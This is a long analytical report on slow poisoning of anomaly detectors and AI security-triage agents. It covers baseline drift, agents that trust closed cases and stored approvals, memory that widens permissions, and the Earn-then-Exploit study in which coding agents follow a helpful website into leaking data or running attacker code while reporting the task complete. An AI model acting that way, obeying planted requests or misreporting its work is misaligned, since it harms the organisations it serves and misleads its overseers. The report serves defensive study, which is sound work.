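Researchers had already moved the baselines of more complicated systems. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main connection points. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds which measurements tend to rise and fall together, to learn the usual pattern of traffic across the network's links. It then flagged large departures from that pattern.

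The attacker in the study controlled one connection point and planned to flood a particular route. During the week before, the attacker added widely varying amounts of junk traffic to that route, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. On clean data, the detector missed 4 percent of floods. After a week in which junk increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10 percent, it missed 24 percent. When the attacker instead raised the volume by 5 percent a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50 percent chance of evading detection.

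Those odds may be too low for an attacker who must succeed on the first attempt, but they are far higher than 4 percent. A later paper on the same kind of attack, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that the gradual version needed much less junk traffic and only moderately more time.

The junk traffic increased the variation that the detector expected, whereas the service account's attacker raised the mean. Many alarms allow for variation, for example by setting the limit at three standard deviations above the mean. The fixed 50 MB margin in the example favors the defender, because if the software calculated the margin from recent variation, an attacker could widen it as well as raise the mean.

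The name "frog-boiling" comes from research on network coordinates, first published in 2009. A network coordinate system gives each computer a position on an imaginary map, where the distance between two computers predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. File-sharing programs use these systems to find nearby computers. Each computer regularly adjusts its position after contacting others, so an attacker can mislead it by reporting false positions or delaying replies.

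Earlier researchers proposed defences that rejected reports too far from what a computer expected. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues got around these defences with small lies, each within the accepted range. In a test on a real network, the median error in predicted travel times was 11 percent without attackers. When 5 percent of the computers were attackers, the error was 28 percent after two hours and 57 percent after 14 hours. By then a victim had contacted each attacker only about ten times.

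Defences based on trust did not solve the problem. In one, a set of trusted computers communicated only with each other and set the parameters of the filter that all the other computers used. The attackers still split the network into two false clusters, but the median error hardly rose, so an operator watching it would have noticed little. Another defence, a reputation system called Veracity, relied on other computers to confirm a reported position. It also accepted errors below a threshold, and the attackers kept their errors below it.

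Kloft and Laskov's cap, which is only about 0.05 radii when attackers supply 5 percent of the data, doesn't apply to these results because it assumes that honest data stays where it is. In a coordinate system, an honest computer that has been misled reports its wrong position to others, which probably helps the error spread. Honest accounts limit drift in a shared baseline only if the attacker's activity doesn't change what those accounts do. A count of closed cases could drift in a similar way if each mistaken closure made the next one more likely.

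### A water plant detector that resisted at first

The main evidence that slow poisoning can fail comes from industrial plants. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used recordings from a small water treatment plant that a university in Singapore built for research. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. A large error signals an anomaly. The detector regularly retrained on new readings, but only on those that had not raised an alert.

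In Kravchik and Shabtai's study, the attacker could falsify a sensor's readings and knew everything about the detector. In a typical attack, a false low reading from a tank makes the plant keep filling the tank until it overflows. Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to search for a series of gradually changing false readings that would lead the detector to accept the final attack and still raise no false alarms about normal operation.

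The algorithms failed on all ten full-strength attacks. When the researchers weakened the attacks, four succeeded. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of them. The fourth had been below the alarm threshold from the start, and halving the threshold stopped it.

The physics of the plant may explain this. Water flowing into a tank changes its level, so a false level reading no longer matches the readings from the flow meter and the valves. An attacker who can falsify only one sensor has to teach the detector a relationship that conflicts with the other sensors' readings.

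Ten months later, however, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported successful poisoning for all seven attacks tried when the detector examined sequences of only two readings. Most took one to three batches of false readings. The extra sensors had blocked two of the seven attacks in the earlier study, and the new detector used the same four sensors for those two.

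The first study used recordings of real attacks, many of which pushed a sensor far beyond any value in the training data. The second study simulated attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, because the researchers did not know the true readings during the real attacks. It also scaled the data and trained the detector differently. The second paper does not discuss the earlier result, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Together, the studies suggest that related sensors can make poisoning harder but don't reliably prevent it.

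The second study also found that longer sequences and lower alarm thresholds usually increased the amount of false data the attacker needed, and defeated some attacks completely. Longer sequences slightly reduced the detector's overall accuracy. Running two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, was particularly effective on artificial data. For the larger of two test attacks, the attacker needed eight batches to poison the short-sequence detector alone and five to poison the long-sequence one alone, but 62 to poison both together.

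Someone who has stolen an account is in a stronger position than the attacker at the water plant, because they can choose together how much data the account sends, when and where. Measuring more of the account's behavior may therefore not reveal a contradiction. Records that the account does not produce are more useful. For instance, if its nightly backups have quadrupled in size, the data they are supposed to copy should have grown too.

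### Learning periods in two products

Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and analyses security logs, includes user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that looks for unusual activity by users and devices. UEBA recalculates a baseline each time it needs one, and Microsoft lists how far back it looks for each kind of comparison. It looks back 10 days to decide whether an action is uncommon for a user, and 180 days to decide whether the user has done it before. It also uses 180 days to compare the action with those of the user's peers and of the whole organisation, but only 7 days to judge whether a burst of operations is unusually large.

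After ten nights of steady activity, an attacker's actions can therefore fill the whole period that Sentinel uses to judge what is uncommon for that user. Sentinel warns about a first-time action on the first night, when the attacker is copying only old brochures, and won't warn about the same action again as long as the attacker repeats it within 180 days. The comparisons with peers and the organisation are harder to shift because they cover a longer period and include other people's behaviour.

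Short look-back periods also help defenders. Ten days after an attacker stops, the activity no longer counts towards the user's 10-day baseline, so the attacker has to keep it up until the real attack. That gives the security team more chances to notice it. Microsoft says Sentinel's separate machine-learning anomaly rules typically have a training period of 7 to 21 days. A six-week build-up would be longer than any of these periods.

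The security company Logpoint sells a user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) product that needs at least 30 days of logs to set a proper baseline and then updates it daily. If an intruder is already active during those 30 days, the first baseline will include the intruder's behaviour. A company that installs the product after a suspected break-in should therefore check the starting data before relying on the alerts.

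Once the 30-day requirement is met, how quickly the baseline can move depends on how much weight each new day receives. If a new day counted for one-thirtieth of the mean in the service account example, the volume would reach 400 MB on night 151 instead of night 51, but it could still keep rising without a cap. A comparison with the account's level several months earlier would reveal the rise, even though no single night looked unusual.

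Logpoint shows why a baseline is useful with the example of Bob, a user whose job requires an average of more than 300 GB of data. A fixed rule about large data access would raise false alarms about Bob, which a learned baseline avoids. But if an intruder had gradually raised the account's usage to that level, a baseline built only from Bob's recent activity would also suppress alarms about the intruder.

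## How do closed cases and past approvals influence the next verdict?

A case history records what people decided about an account. Those decisions should be harder for an attacker to shift than a baseline of the account's activity, because an analyst can notice things that an average leaves out. How much harder depends on how carefully the analysts decided and on what the agent does with their decisions. Elastic, whose researchers demonstrated reputation seeding, has described the agents in its own SOC in unusual detail, including parts of their prompts.

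### Elastic's triage system

Musquez (2026), one of the company's automation engineers, described the system in *Articles by Maggie Musquez* in August 2026. In an earlier version, the agents looked only at the current alert and the data they could search. Their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60 percent of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong paragraph took longer than investigating the case themselves.

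The newer version begins with ordinary database queries, which Elastic prefers to agents for predictable look-ups because queries are faster and cheaper. One query fetches the investigation guide, a set of instructions that engineers wrote for that detection rule. Another checks the personnel system to see whether the user joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a riskier department such as the help desk. A third retrieves closed cases that the same rule produced in the last 30 days. For each case, it returns the analyst's verdict and written summary, the AI's earlier verdict and confidence, and any note that the AI was wrong.

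An agent called the Pattern Finder then compares the old cases with the new alert. Its prompt states that the outcome the analyst picked "should be seen as the truth", and so should the analyst's summary. But the agent has to consider whether the AI's own earlier verdicts are usually right for this type of case. It reports what percentage of the last 50 cases were false positives or benign, whether the activity is rare or common, and how severe the alert seems. It must also link to any earlier case with exactly the same activity.

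The Pattern Finder has no tools, so it cannot run queries. According to Elastic, this prevents injected content from overriding its behaviour. Removing tools limits the damage a hidden instruction could do, but a harmless record built up by an attacker contains no instructions. If the Pattern Finder reported that the last thirty nightly copies were harmless, it would be working as designed.

Next, an investigating agent receives the pattern report, the guide and the alert. It follows the guide first and uses general triage steps to fill any gaps. Unlike the Pattern Finder, it can search for more evidence. It has to describe what a malicious version of the event would look like, decide whether this event matches, and explain whether the alert fits or contradicts the pattern report. This step is the system's best chance to catch the last night of the invented case, because the agent could check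 which files left the network, though whether it does depends largely on the guide.

A third agent, the Summarizer, combines the two reports into a comment for the analyst. The comment opens with the verdict, a confidence percentage and a one- or two-sentence summary for someone with five seconds to read it. Elastic's instructions for this summary are "no jargon, no hedging", so any doubts the investigating agent expressed may appear only in the percentage and the longer text.

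The summary also goes to the team's Slack channel, where analysts can press a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it.

For the next 30 days, the Pattern Finder can read that closure as a human decision. It formally is one, but the analyst may have spent only a few seconds on it. Elastic doesn't specify what the button writes in the closure notes, or whether the notes go into the summary field that the Pattern Finder treats as true. If the button copies the AI's reasons into that field, the next agent will read them as an analyst's explanation.

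Suppose an analyst thoroughly investigated the service account's first nightly copy, and later closures relied on that work. By the end of the sixth week, the 30-day limit excludes the first twelve days of cases from the look-up. The agent then finds thirty quick closures and may never see the one investigation behind them.

### Closing alerts without a click

Some parts of Elastic's SOC can close alerts without human action. A companion post by Elastic describes a pipeline that first runs up to 16 queries to check whether an alert from an online service came from known company infrastructure. One query looks for a low-risk login from the same internet address in the past 24 hours. If any query finds a match, the pipeline closes the alert without using AI.

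For the remaining alerts, the workflow gathers data from more than 20 sources. These include recent cases with the same observables (details such as addresses or file hashes), and the workflow flags any in which the same alert was judged a false positive. An initial agent reads the data. If it judges the alert a false positive with high confidence, the workflow closes the alert, usually within a minute of its arrival. Otherwise, specialist agents investigate and a final agent reviews the case, and the workflow can then close it too.

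Elastic, for example, forbids its specialist agent for Mac computers from judging whether an event is harmful. The agent must report only what happened, so that its interpretation doesn't bias the final verdict. This is a sensible precaution, but before making its own assessment, the initial agent receives a similar past case that someone has already marked as a false positive.

Elastic now sells a version of this. According to Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, the product considers an alert's "prior resolution history" along with related alerts and their frequency. Automatic closing is off until the customer turns it on, and it applies only to false positives above a confidence threshold that the customer sets. Elastic recommends starting with notes and tags, and tracking missed attacks more closely than queue length. The threshold is a good defence against ambiguous alerts but a weaker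 one against a harmless record built up by an attacker, because a long run of harmless closures gives the agent a reason to be more confident.

In its own SOC, Elastic decided to let AI close 12 percent of cases on its own, as Musquez describes in another post.

### What agreement with analysts measures

After the changes, the agents' verdicts matched the analysts' closures 92 percent of the time. Elastic did not switch models, so the extra context probably explains most of the improvement. But the team added the investigation guides, the personnel data and the closed cases together, and has not published a separate result for each. The guides could account for much of the gain, because they tell the agent how to handle that exact type of alert.

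A better test would run the same tickets with and without past cases. *Giving an AI SOC a Memory*, a blog post by vinayvobbili about a home-built SOC system, describes a switch for doing this. The post treats the value of precedent as a hypothesis and warns that an old case could "anchor an agent on a stale verdict". The system can compare its verdicts with more than 32,000 historical tickets, each marked by whether a human escalated it, but the post gives no results. Even a favourable result would be weak evidence about patient attackers unless some of the tickets involved them.

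The 92 percent figure also doesn't show how many attacks the agents caught. Elastic illustrates the value of case history with a rule that fired 50 times, 48 of them false positives. On that rule, an agent that closed every alert without reading it would agree with the analysts 96 percent of the time and miss the other two alerts. A team needs to know how many of the 8 percent of disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed attacks, but Elastic's post doesn't give that split.

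Giving an agent the analysts' past decisions should also make it better at predicting their next one, whether or not the analysts are right. Suppose analysts have closed thirty nightly copies as maintenance. If the agent escalates the thirty-first and a hurried analyst closes it like the others, the dashboard records an AI error. The Pattern Finder will then treat that "error" as evidence that the agent escalates too readily.

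The analysts' decisions are not independent of the agent's either. Microsoft's randomised trial of its phishing agent also measured this. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email, while a control group of 52 had no AI help. (The other 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved.)

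Each queue contained one malicious email for which Bono had replaced the agent's correct verdict with "non-malicious" and a plausible reason. Of the analysts who saw the false verdict, 46 percent (about 26 of 56) missed that email, compared with 17 percent (about 9 of 52) of the control group. The first group had been told that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95 percent correct, so they had reason to rely on them. The same reliance helped them with harmless emails, which they judged correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the control group.

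Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing emails that the agent considers harmless, since they will probably agree with it. That may be true for their workload, but it also means that an analyst's approval in the case history is weak confirmation that an email was harmless, particularly if it took only one click.

When an analyst overrules an AI and closes a ticket as benign, it doesn't always mean that nothing bad happened. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC. On seven tickets, the assistant's draft verdict was "malicious" but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of these was a clear mistake by the assistant, which had treated a malware sample in the alert's reference notes as if it were on the computer. In some other cases, the analyst chose "benign" because the network had already dropped the traffic.

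Labelling blocked traffic "benign" is a reasonable way to close a ticket, because nobody has to do anything more about it. But an agent that later reads "benign" as "harmless" would treat a blocked attack as evidence that the attacker is safe. By Elastic's measure, the assistant would also have been wrong on all seven tickets.

### Counting harmless cases

Elastic's example of 48 false positives in 50 firings shows how a growing record can change a verdict. Assume that the other two alerts were attacks, and that before seeing any cases the agent considers every possible rate of attacks equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary case of each kind, so the odds that the next alert is malicious are

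(2 + 1) to (48 + 1), or 3 to 49.

This is a probability of about 6 percent. Suppose the agent then finds that the new alert involves an unusually large transfer, which is ten times more likely in an attack than in harmless activity. The odds rise to 30 to 49, a probability of 30/79, or 38 percent. If the SOC escalates anything at 30 percent or above, a person will examine the alert.

If the rule had fired harmlessly another 50 times first, the odds before the new evidence would have been 3 to 99. The same large transfer would then raise them only to 30 to 99, a probability of 23 percent, and the agent would close the alert.

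The attacker needs only 22 of the 50 firings. After 21, the probability is exactly 30 percent, and one more takes it below the threshold. At one alert a night, this would take about three weeks, which fits inside Elastic's 30-day look-up.

Counting only the most recent cases can make the problem worse. Elastic's Pattern Finder reports a percentage for the last 50 cases. If 50 harmless closures follow the two attacks, the attacks no longer count, the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 51, and the new evidence raises the probability to only 16 percent.

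| Cases counted | Odds of malice before the new evidence | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 48 harmless, 2 malicious | 3 to 49 | 38% |
| The same, plus 22 harmless | 3 to 71 | 29.7% |
| The same, plus 50 harmless | 3 to 99 | 23% |
| Only the latest 50, all harmless | 1 to 51 | 16% |

This arithmetic assumes that each case comes from a process that doesn't change. The assumption works well for a rule that misfires whenever a certain printer restarts, because the restarts don't depend on how many earlier alerts were harmless. In the invented case, the attacker made the extra 50 firings harmless on purpose and can make the next one harmful.

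A better calculation would ask how many attackers would have behaved this well for this long. Let *w* be the share of attackers who would still be waiting after the extra 50 firings, and assume that an honest account would have stayed harmless throughout. The odds before the new evidence are then 3*w* to 49, and after it they are

30*w* to 49.

If every attacker would have waited, *w* is 1 and the extra firings leave the probability at 38 percent. If half would have waited, the probability is 23 percent, almost exactly what simple counting gives. Simple counting therefore makes sense here only if about half of attackers would have given themselves away by then. The alert stays at or above the 30 percent threshold as long as *w* is at least 0.7.

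The two methods also differ as the record grows. Counting lowers the probability to 17 percent after another 50 harmless firings, and keeps lowering it after that. But once only patient attackers remain, as in the earlier example of 1,000 service accounts, more waiting should hardly change the probability. Nobody has a good estimate of *w*.

Counting each account once would remove much of the problem. If the extra 50 firings all came from the service account, they would add only one harmless case. The odds would then be 3 to 50, and the probability after the new evidence would be 37.5 percent. Elastic looks up cases by rule, so its total combines all accounts that triggered the rule, and one account's harmless alerts can make the next alert on any other account look safer. However, the Pattern Finder also receives user names and addresses, and its prompt includes instructions to look for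 repeat offenders and recurring infrastructure. It could detect that most of the cases concern one account, but it might treat this as either a persistent problem or an established routine.

A language model doesn't necessarily reason in this way. It processes the percentage and the old cases as text, and research on how models use such examples is mixed. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites Min and colleagues, who found in 2022 that randomly labelling examples often had little effect on a model's accuracy, and Wei and colleagues, who found in 2023 that larger models could follow deliberately reversed labels. It also cites Temkit, who found in 2026 that the positive or negative tone of earlier turns shifted the later judgements of 12 models, mostly on items they were uncertain about. Models are likely to be uncertain about ambiguous alerts too.

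The facts of a past case can have a different effect from its recorded outcome. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones, and *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* reports a similar contrast when models read the facts of earlier cases. A customer database leaving the network might therefore look more alarming to an agent that has just read about old brochures leaving on thirty earlier nights. This would help the defender only if the agent sees what was sent on those nights, rather than just a summary such as "96 percent false positive or benign."

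### An approval to run certutil.exe

Unlike a closed case, which describes a single past event, an approval concerns what may happen again, so one entry can influence many verdicts without any counting of past cases. Dropzone AI's *Context Memory* describes a commercial security agent that stores approvals among other facts about a customer's organisation. Teams can write these facts by hand or import them from their ticket and document systems, and the agent also creates them from analysts' notes.

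It adds an entry when an analyst confirms that an alert is malicious, or changes the verdict to malicious or benign. Confirming a benign verdict is not listed as a trigger, so quiet nights that the agent already considers harmless would leave no new entry. In the invented case, the first night would probably matter most, because the agent is suspicious then and an analyst overrules it and explains why.

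Dropzone AI warns analysts that "This is allowed" is too vague to be useful and recommends specific notes such as "Emily Eaton is approved to run `certutil.exe`". Certutil is a Windows program for managing digital certificates, but it can also download and decode files, so intruders sometimes use it to bring in their own software.

The recommended note is much better than the vague one, but it can still leave out most of what the analyst knew. Suppose an administrator named Eaton ran certutil on one web server on a Tuesday to install a renewed certificate, with approval from Eaton's manager. The note records that Eaton ran certutil, but not why, on which server or when.

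| Later event | Did the manager approve it? | Does it fit the stored note? |
|---|---|---|
| Eaton finishes installing the certificate that afternoon | Yes | Yes |
| Eaton's account uses certutil to download a program from an unknown website | No: different purpose | Yes |
| Eaton's account runs certutil on the payroll server | No: different target | Yes |
| Eaton's account runs certutil a year later, after Eaton has changed jobs | No: different time | Yes |
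| A colleague's account runs certutil | No: different person | No, but the agent may still retrieve the note |

The person's identity is also less certain than the note suggests. The manager trusted Emily Eaton, but the agent sees only an account with that name. If someone steals Eaton's password, the thief also benefits from the approval.

The last row of the table depends on how the agent searches its memory. Dropzone AI retrieves facts by similar meaning, not exact wording. This helps it find notes that describe the same thing as an alert in different words, but it can also bring in facts about other people and situations. In Dropzone's own example, the fact that the engineering team is in North America influences the analysis of a login from Paris by an IT administrator. That fact would probably make the agent more suspicious, so wide retrieval doesn't always favour the attacker. It would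 with the certutil note, because an agent investigating a colleague in Eaton's team, or a different Windows tool, could find the approval and treat it as evidence that administrators there do this kind of thing.

Dropzone anticipates part of this. It says in its documentation that the memory is a source of evidence, not decision logic, and that a particular use of a VPN provider (a service that hides where a connection comes from) can be suspicious even if the company allows that provider. Dropzone also admits that the search sometimes returns irrelevant facts, and advises customers to remove old entries. But "approved to run" is already close to a decision. Microsoft's lesson memory has a similar problem in its hrtools.com example, where one sentence covers every later email from a vendor.

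The case memory that vinayvobbili built uses exact matching, which is narrower. It retrieves an old case only if that case shares a hard indicator with the new one, such as a file hash, domain or internet address, and the model then decides whether the match is relevant. A colleague's alert would not bring up Eaton's case just because the two sound alike. But exact matching would still return the attacker's own record for the service account, because the domain is the same every night.

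### How agents widen permissions

When agents record an approval in memory, they can leave out its limits. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested this with tasks in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Seven language models kept a running record of what an agent was allowed to do as permissions changed, and two models then acted on the records. With one type of memory, the models keeping the record entered a permission that did not exist for up to 45.4 percent of unauthorised requests. Once the false permission was in memory, the acting models used it in 99.0 percent of trials.

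The 45.4 percent is the highest rate, so it doesn't describe a typical model. The second figure is more worrying for a SOC, because it suggests that an agent will rarely question a permission it finds in its memory. No outsider has to plant a false memory, because the agent can create one while summarising accurate material, such as an earned benign history. Cerruti and colleagues found that safeguards on the memory reduced the errors but could also block legitimate actions.

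In an example from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a student emailed a university office about a good grade and asked it to confirm that a course waiver was now fully approved. The agent replied that it was, cleared the student to register for a specific class, and gave a deadline of July 20. It had copied all of this from an approval in its memory without checking whether the student now met the conditions. An agent in a SOC could similarly find last month's closure, "confirmed with the system owner", and repeat it as though somebody had called the owner again.

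An accurate memory can also mislead an agent. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave agents memories of ordinary requests and correct procedures, then set them tasks that those memories did not cover. The agents overgeneralised from the memories, even though none were false and no attacker was involved. Because the researchers scripted the earlier interactions and deliberately chose such tasks, the experiments show that this can happen but not how often it would happen in normal use.

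*The Memory Trap* suggests that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that an agent should ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. Eaton's note might then read, "On 3 March, Emily Eaton ran certutil on web server 4 to install a renewed certificate. Eaton's manager approved this change only." An agent could still retrieve the note for the wrong alert, but it would have the details to tell the two cases apart. However, Eaton's next certificate would need another check. For a tool that administrators use every day, such checks could bring back many of the alerts that the memory was supposed to remove.

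### Intruders who use built-in tools

Approvals of this kind matter because capable intruders often use programs already on the computer, a technique called "living off the land". The intruder does not need to bring in malware that a scanner might recognise, and each command looks like something an administrator could have typed.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, is a well-documented example. In May 2023, US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned that the group relied heavily on built-in Windows tools, including wmic, ntdsutil, netsh and PowerShell, to blend in with normal activity. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks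 for at least five years.

According to the 2024 advisory, the group also studied its victims' staff, security measures and usual behaviour. In some cases, it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours so as not to trigger alerts. This is good evidence that real intruders try to look routine, and that some can stay for much longer than the six weeks in the invented case. Volt Typhoon apparently aimed to avoid alerts altogether. The advisories do not show that it deliberately set off harmless alerts so that analysts would close them, or that it tried to influence an AI agent.

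Even so, an approval that named only a person and a tool would have been very useful to such a group. Administrators use ntdsutil to maintain Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts. The tool can also copy the directory's database, which would give an intruder the scrambled passwords of everyone in the company. "This administrator is approved to run ntdsutil" covers both a legitimate backup and a theft, and an agent can tell them apart only by checking where the copy went and whether anyone had scheduled a backup.

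## Do language-model agents trust a source more after it has behaved well?

Researchers have run few experiments in security triage on how much weight a language model gives to a source's record of good behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents that take advice from websites, guards that decide whether an agent may use a tool, and groups of models that exchange messages. In this research, a model trusts a source more if it becomes more likely to follow the source's requests or accept the source's claims.

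### A website that helps before it harms

The most direct experiment is in *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, November 2026), which tested coding agents. These agents write and run software, and can also browse the web and operate a company's business systems. In the Earn-then-Exploit attack, a website gives an agent real help with its task several times, then asks for something harmful.

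The researchers built 56 simulated workplaces by combining eight kinds of work, such as paying expenses or running backups, with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or deleting records. In each workplace, an agent received an ordinary task, searched a private copy of the web and found the attacker's guide to that task. The first five pages of the guide gave correct advice, and the agent could check each page's advice for itself, for instance by testing whether a connection worked. The sixth page presented a harmful action as the next step of the task.

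The agent could always finish the task safely without that step. A server recorded whether the harmful action had taken effect, so the researchers didn't rely on the agent's own account. When they replaced the sixth page with further real help, the server recorded no harmful actions.

With the harmful page in place, Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, carried out the harmful action in 48 of the 56 workplaces (85.7 percent). ZCode, running GLM-5.3-Flash, did so in 67.9 percent, and QwenCode, running Qwen3.7-Plus, in 60.7 percent. Four older attacks, which showed the agent a malicious instruction without helping it first, had average success rates between 19.6 and 32.1 percent.

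In one workplace, the agent had to connect two business systems. It installed a connector from the attacker's website, the connector worked, and all the data arrived. The agent then followed a notice on the site and loaded an extra package of rules, which let the attacker run code in the part of the system that handled orders. It reported that everything was done, so a manager who checked only whether the job was finished would have seen nothing wrong.

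Xu and colleagues then tested two of the agents with zero, one, three or five rounds of help before the harmful request. The attack success rate rose from 25.0 percent with no help to 85.7 percent with five rounds on Codex, and from 37.5 to 67.9 percent on ZCode.

The paper's comparison of the seven kinds of harm contradicts itself. It reports that all three agents fell for every attack involving unauthorised statements to outsiders, then that ZCode resisted nearly all of them. The totals and the results for different amounts of help don't depend on that passage.

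### How much of this is trust?

The attacker had up to two attempts in each workplace and needed only one to succeed, which raises every figure. If the attempts were independent and every workplace were equally difficult, 85.7 percent over two attempts would mean about 62 percent per attempt, and 25.0 percent about 13 percent. The help would still make a large difference to an attacker with only one attempt.

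A more serious complication is that the sixth page was also very persuasive. It cited an official-looking policy, offered a shortcut, warned of a loss and set a deadline, and the website had official-looking branding. When the researchers removed these elements one at a time but kept the five rounds of help, the attack became much weaker.

| What the website did | Codex | ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| Made the full request without helping first | 25.0% | 37.5% |
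| Helped five times, then made the request without citing a policy | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| Helped five times, then made the full request | 85.7% | 67.9% |

Without the policy, the attack on Codex worked in 7 of 56 workplaces after five rounds of help. That is fewer than the 14 in which it worked with no help, though a difference that small could be chance. Removing any of the other elements also left the attack's success rate at 29 percent or below. Earned trust was therefore not enough on its own. The help seems to have made Codex more willing to accept a persuasive reason, but not to obey just any request from a website that had been useful.

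This is hard to apply to the invented case of the stolen service account. The attacker there cites no policy and sets no deadline, and so relies almost entirely on the record, which is closer to the weak version of the attack. But the attacker also needs much less from the agent. Codex had to do something plainly outside its task, such as deleting an archive, whereas a triage agent only has to close an alert, which is part of its routine work.

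The experiment also can't show whether the agent complies because it trusts the website or because it is continuing a procedure it has already started. After five pages, the agent has installed the site's software and is halfway through the procedure, so a sixth step looks like a continuation. A test could separate these explanations by giving the same five rounds of help and then having a different website make the harmful request. Xu and colleagues didn't try this, but they added five rounds of help to two of the older attacks. On ZCode, both attacks went from 25.0 percent to more than 50 percent. On Codex, both reached only 32.1 percent, from 23.2 and 14.3 percent. The help may have made ZCode more compliant in general, while compliance on Codex may still have depended on the request fitting the job.

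Newer models did not always resist better. In the same software, the older GLM-5.1 carried out the harmful action in 25.0 percent of workplaces, compared with 67.9 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the older model making extra checks while the newer one went ahead with the task. This is only one pair of models, and "Flash" usually marks a version optimised for speed, so age may not be the main difference.

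The researchers also put their help pages on the public web, without any harmful request, and let ZCode search for them through Bing. ZCode found the right page for 46 of the 56 tasks and followed it for 43. An attacker who knows roughly what an agent will search for can therefore get it to accept help from an unknown website. Xu and colleagues conclude that the whole attack works on the public web, but a test with harmless pages is not enough to show that. They also propose a defence that checks who authorised an action separately from whether the advice is sound.

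### The same argument from a friendlier source

An earlier study, *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025), kept the request constant and changed only the relationship between the models. It had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each talk to a copy of itself. One copy tried to change the other's answer to a contentious question, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere or which of two politicians had done more good.

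In some runs, the two copies first exchanged three rounds of friendly conversation. In others, the researchers inserted a friendly conversation they had written, or told the model in its instructions that the two had a relationship, such as a long collaboration. The persuader always used the same argument on a given question. All three methods made the models easier to persuade, although the effect on Gemini was smaller for one of the two sets of questions.

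The persuader had not earned this by giving the other model help that it could check, and in some runs the relationship existed only as a sentence in the instructions. A line in a case file such as "long-standing trusted partner" might therefore affect how a security agent reads the rest of the file, even if nobody recorded what the partner had done to earn that description. However, Buyl and colleagues tested opinions and general knowledge, where changing an answer has few consequences for the model.

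They also asked the models how much they trusted their partners, using a questionnaire that psychologists developed for couples, and had them play games in which they could invest money with the partner. Across the different preparations, the answers and the investments had either little correlation with how easily the models were persuaded or a strongly negative one. When the stakes were high, DeepSeek invested less after friendly conversation. To find out how much its agent relies on an account's history, a security team would therefore have to change the history and see whether the verdict changes, rather than ask the agent.

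### Tools that behave well during testing

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that behave plausibly while an agent tries them out. Each tool does harm only when a later request contains a particular combination of settings, such as exporting a document with change tracking switched off.

The researchers adapted tasks from five existing test collections into 1,970 episodes. In each episode, an agent made three exploratory calls to a tool: one to look at an ordinary response, one to check that the tool had returned the right object, and one to run a trial in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). A guard, a separate program that can stop the agent, then had to allow or reject one final call. The researchers paired the malicious episodes with safe ones in which the task and the tool looked the same but the final call kept a safeguard, such as a review.

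Three existing guards allowed every malicious call. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, allowed 22.2 percent of them but also rejected 80.4 percent of normal calls. The researchers' own guard, a small language model they trained on such episodes, allowed 4.2 percent of malicious calls and rejected 5.0 percent of normal ones.

The three guards that allowed 100 percent of malicious calls also allowed every normal call, so they weren't distinguishing between safe and harmful calls at all. Yan and colleagues didn't test them on the same calls without the exploratory history, so we can't tell whether the earlier good behaviour made any difference. In another test with unfamiliar tools, one of the three allowed only 8.3 percent of malicious calls, but it also rejected 26.7 percent of normal ones.

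GPT-5.4 did better with a longer history, the reverse of what happened to the coding agents. On a separate set of 170 episodes, it allowed every call when given only one or two rounds of exploration. With three rounds, it stopped 56 percent of the malicious calls but also rejected 29 percent of the normal ones. Its overall performance was best with six rounds.

The likely explanation is that these tools left clues. In the paper's worked example, two of the three exploratory calls returned a warning that the checksum, a short code that changes when data changes, no longer matched, so a longer record of such a tool contains more warnings. A service account that copies old brochures every night produces no warnings, so ten more nights of records would not help an agent in the same way.

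The study also shows why a guard should not ignore history altogether. Much of what made a call safe or dangerous was visible only in how the tool had behaved before. When one version of the trained guard saw only the final call, it rejected 89.0 percent of normal calls. When it also saw the exploratory calls, it rejected 18.8 percent and allowed about the same share of malicious ones.

### A trust record for groups of agents

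Some systems keep an explicit record of each participant's conduct. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for groups of language-model agents that work together by exchanging messages. The system scores each message for six faults, including factual errors, contradictions and irrelevance, and blocks messages that score too badly. It also logs the scores under the sender's name. If it has flagged more than 80 percent of a sender's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes that agent from the group.

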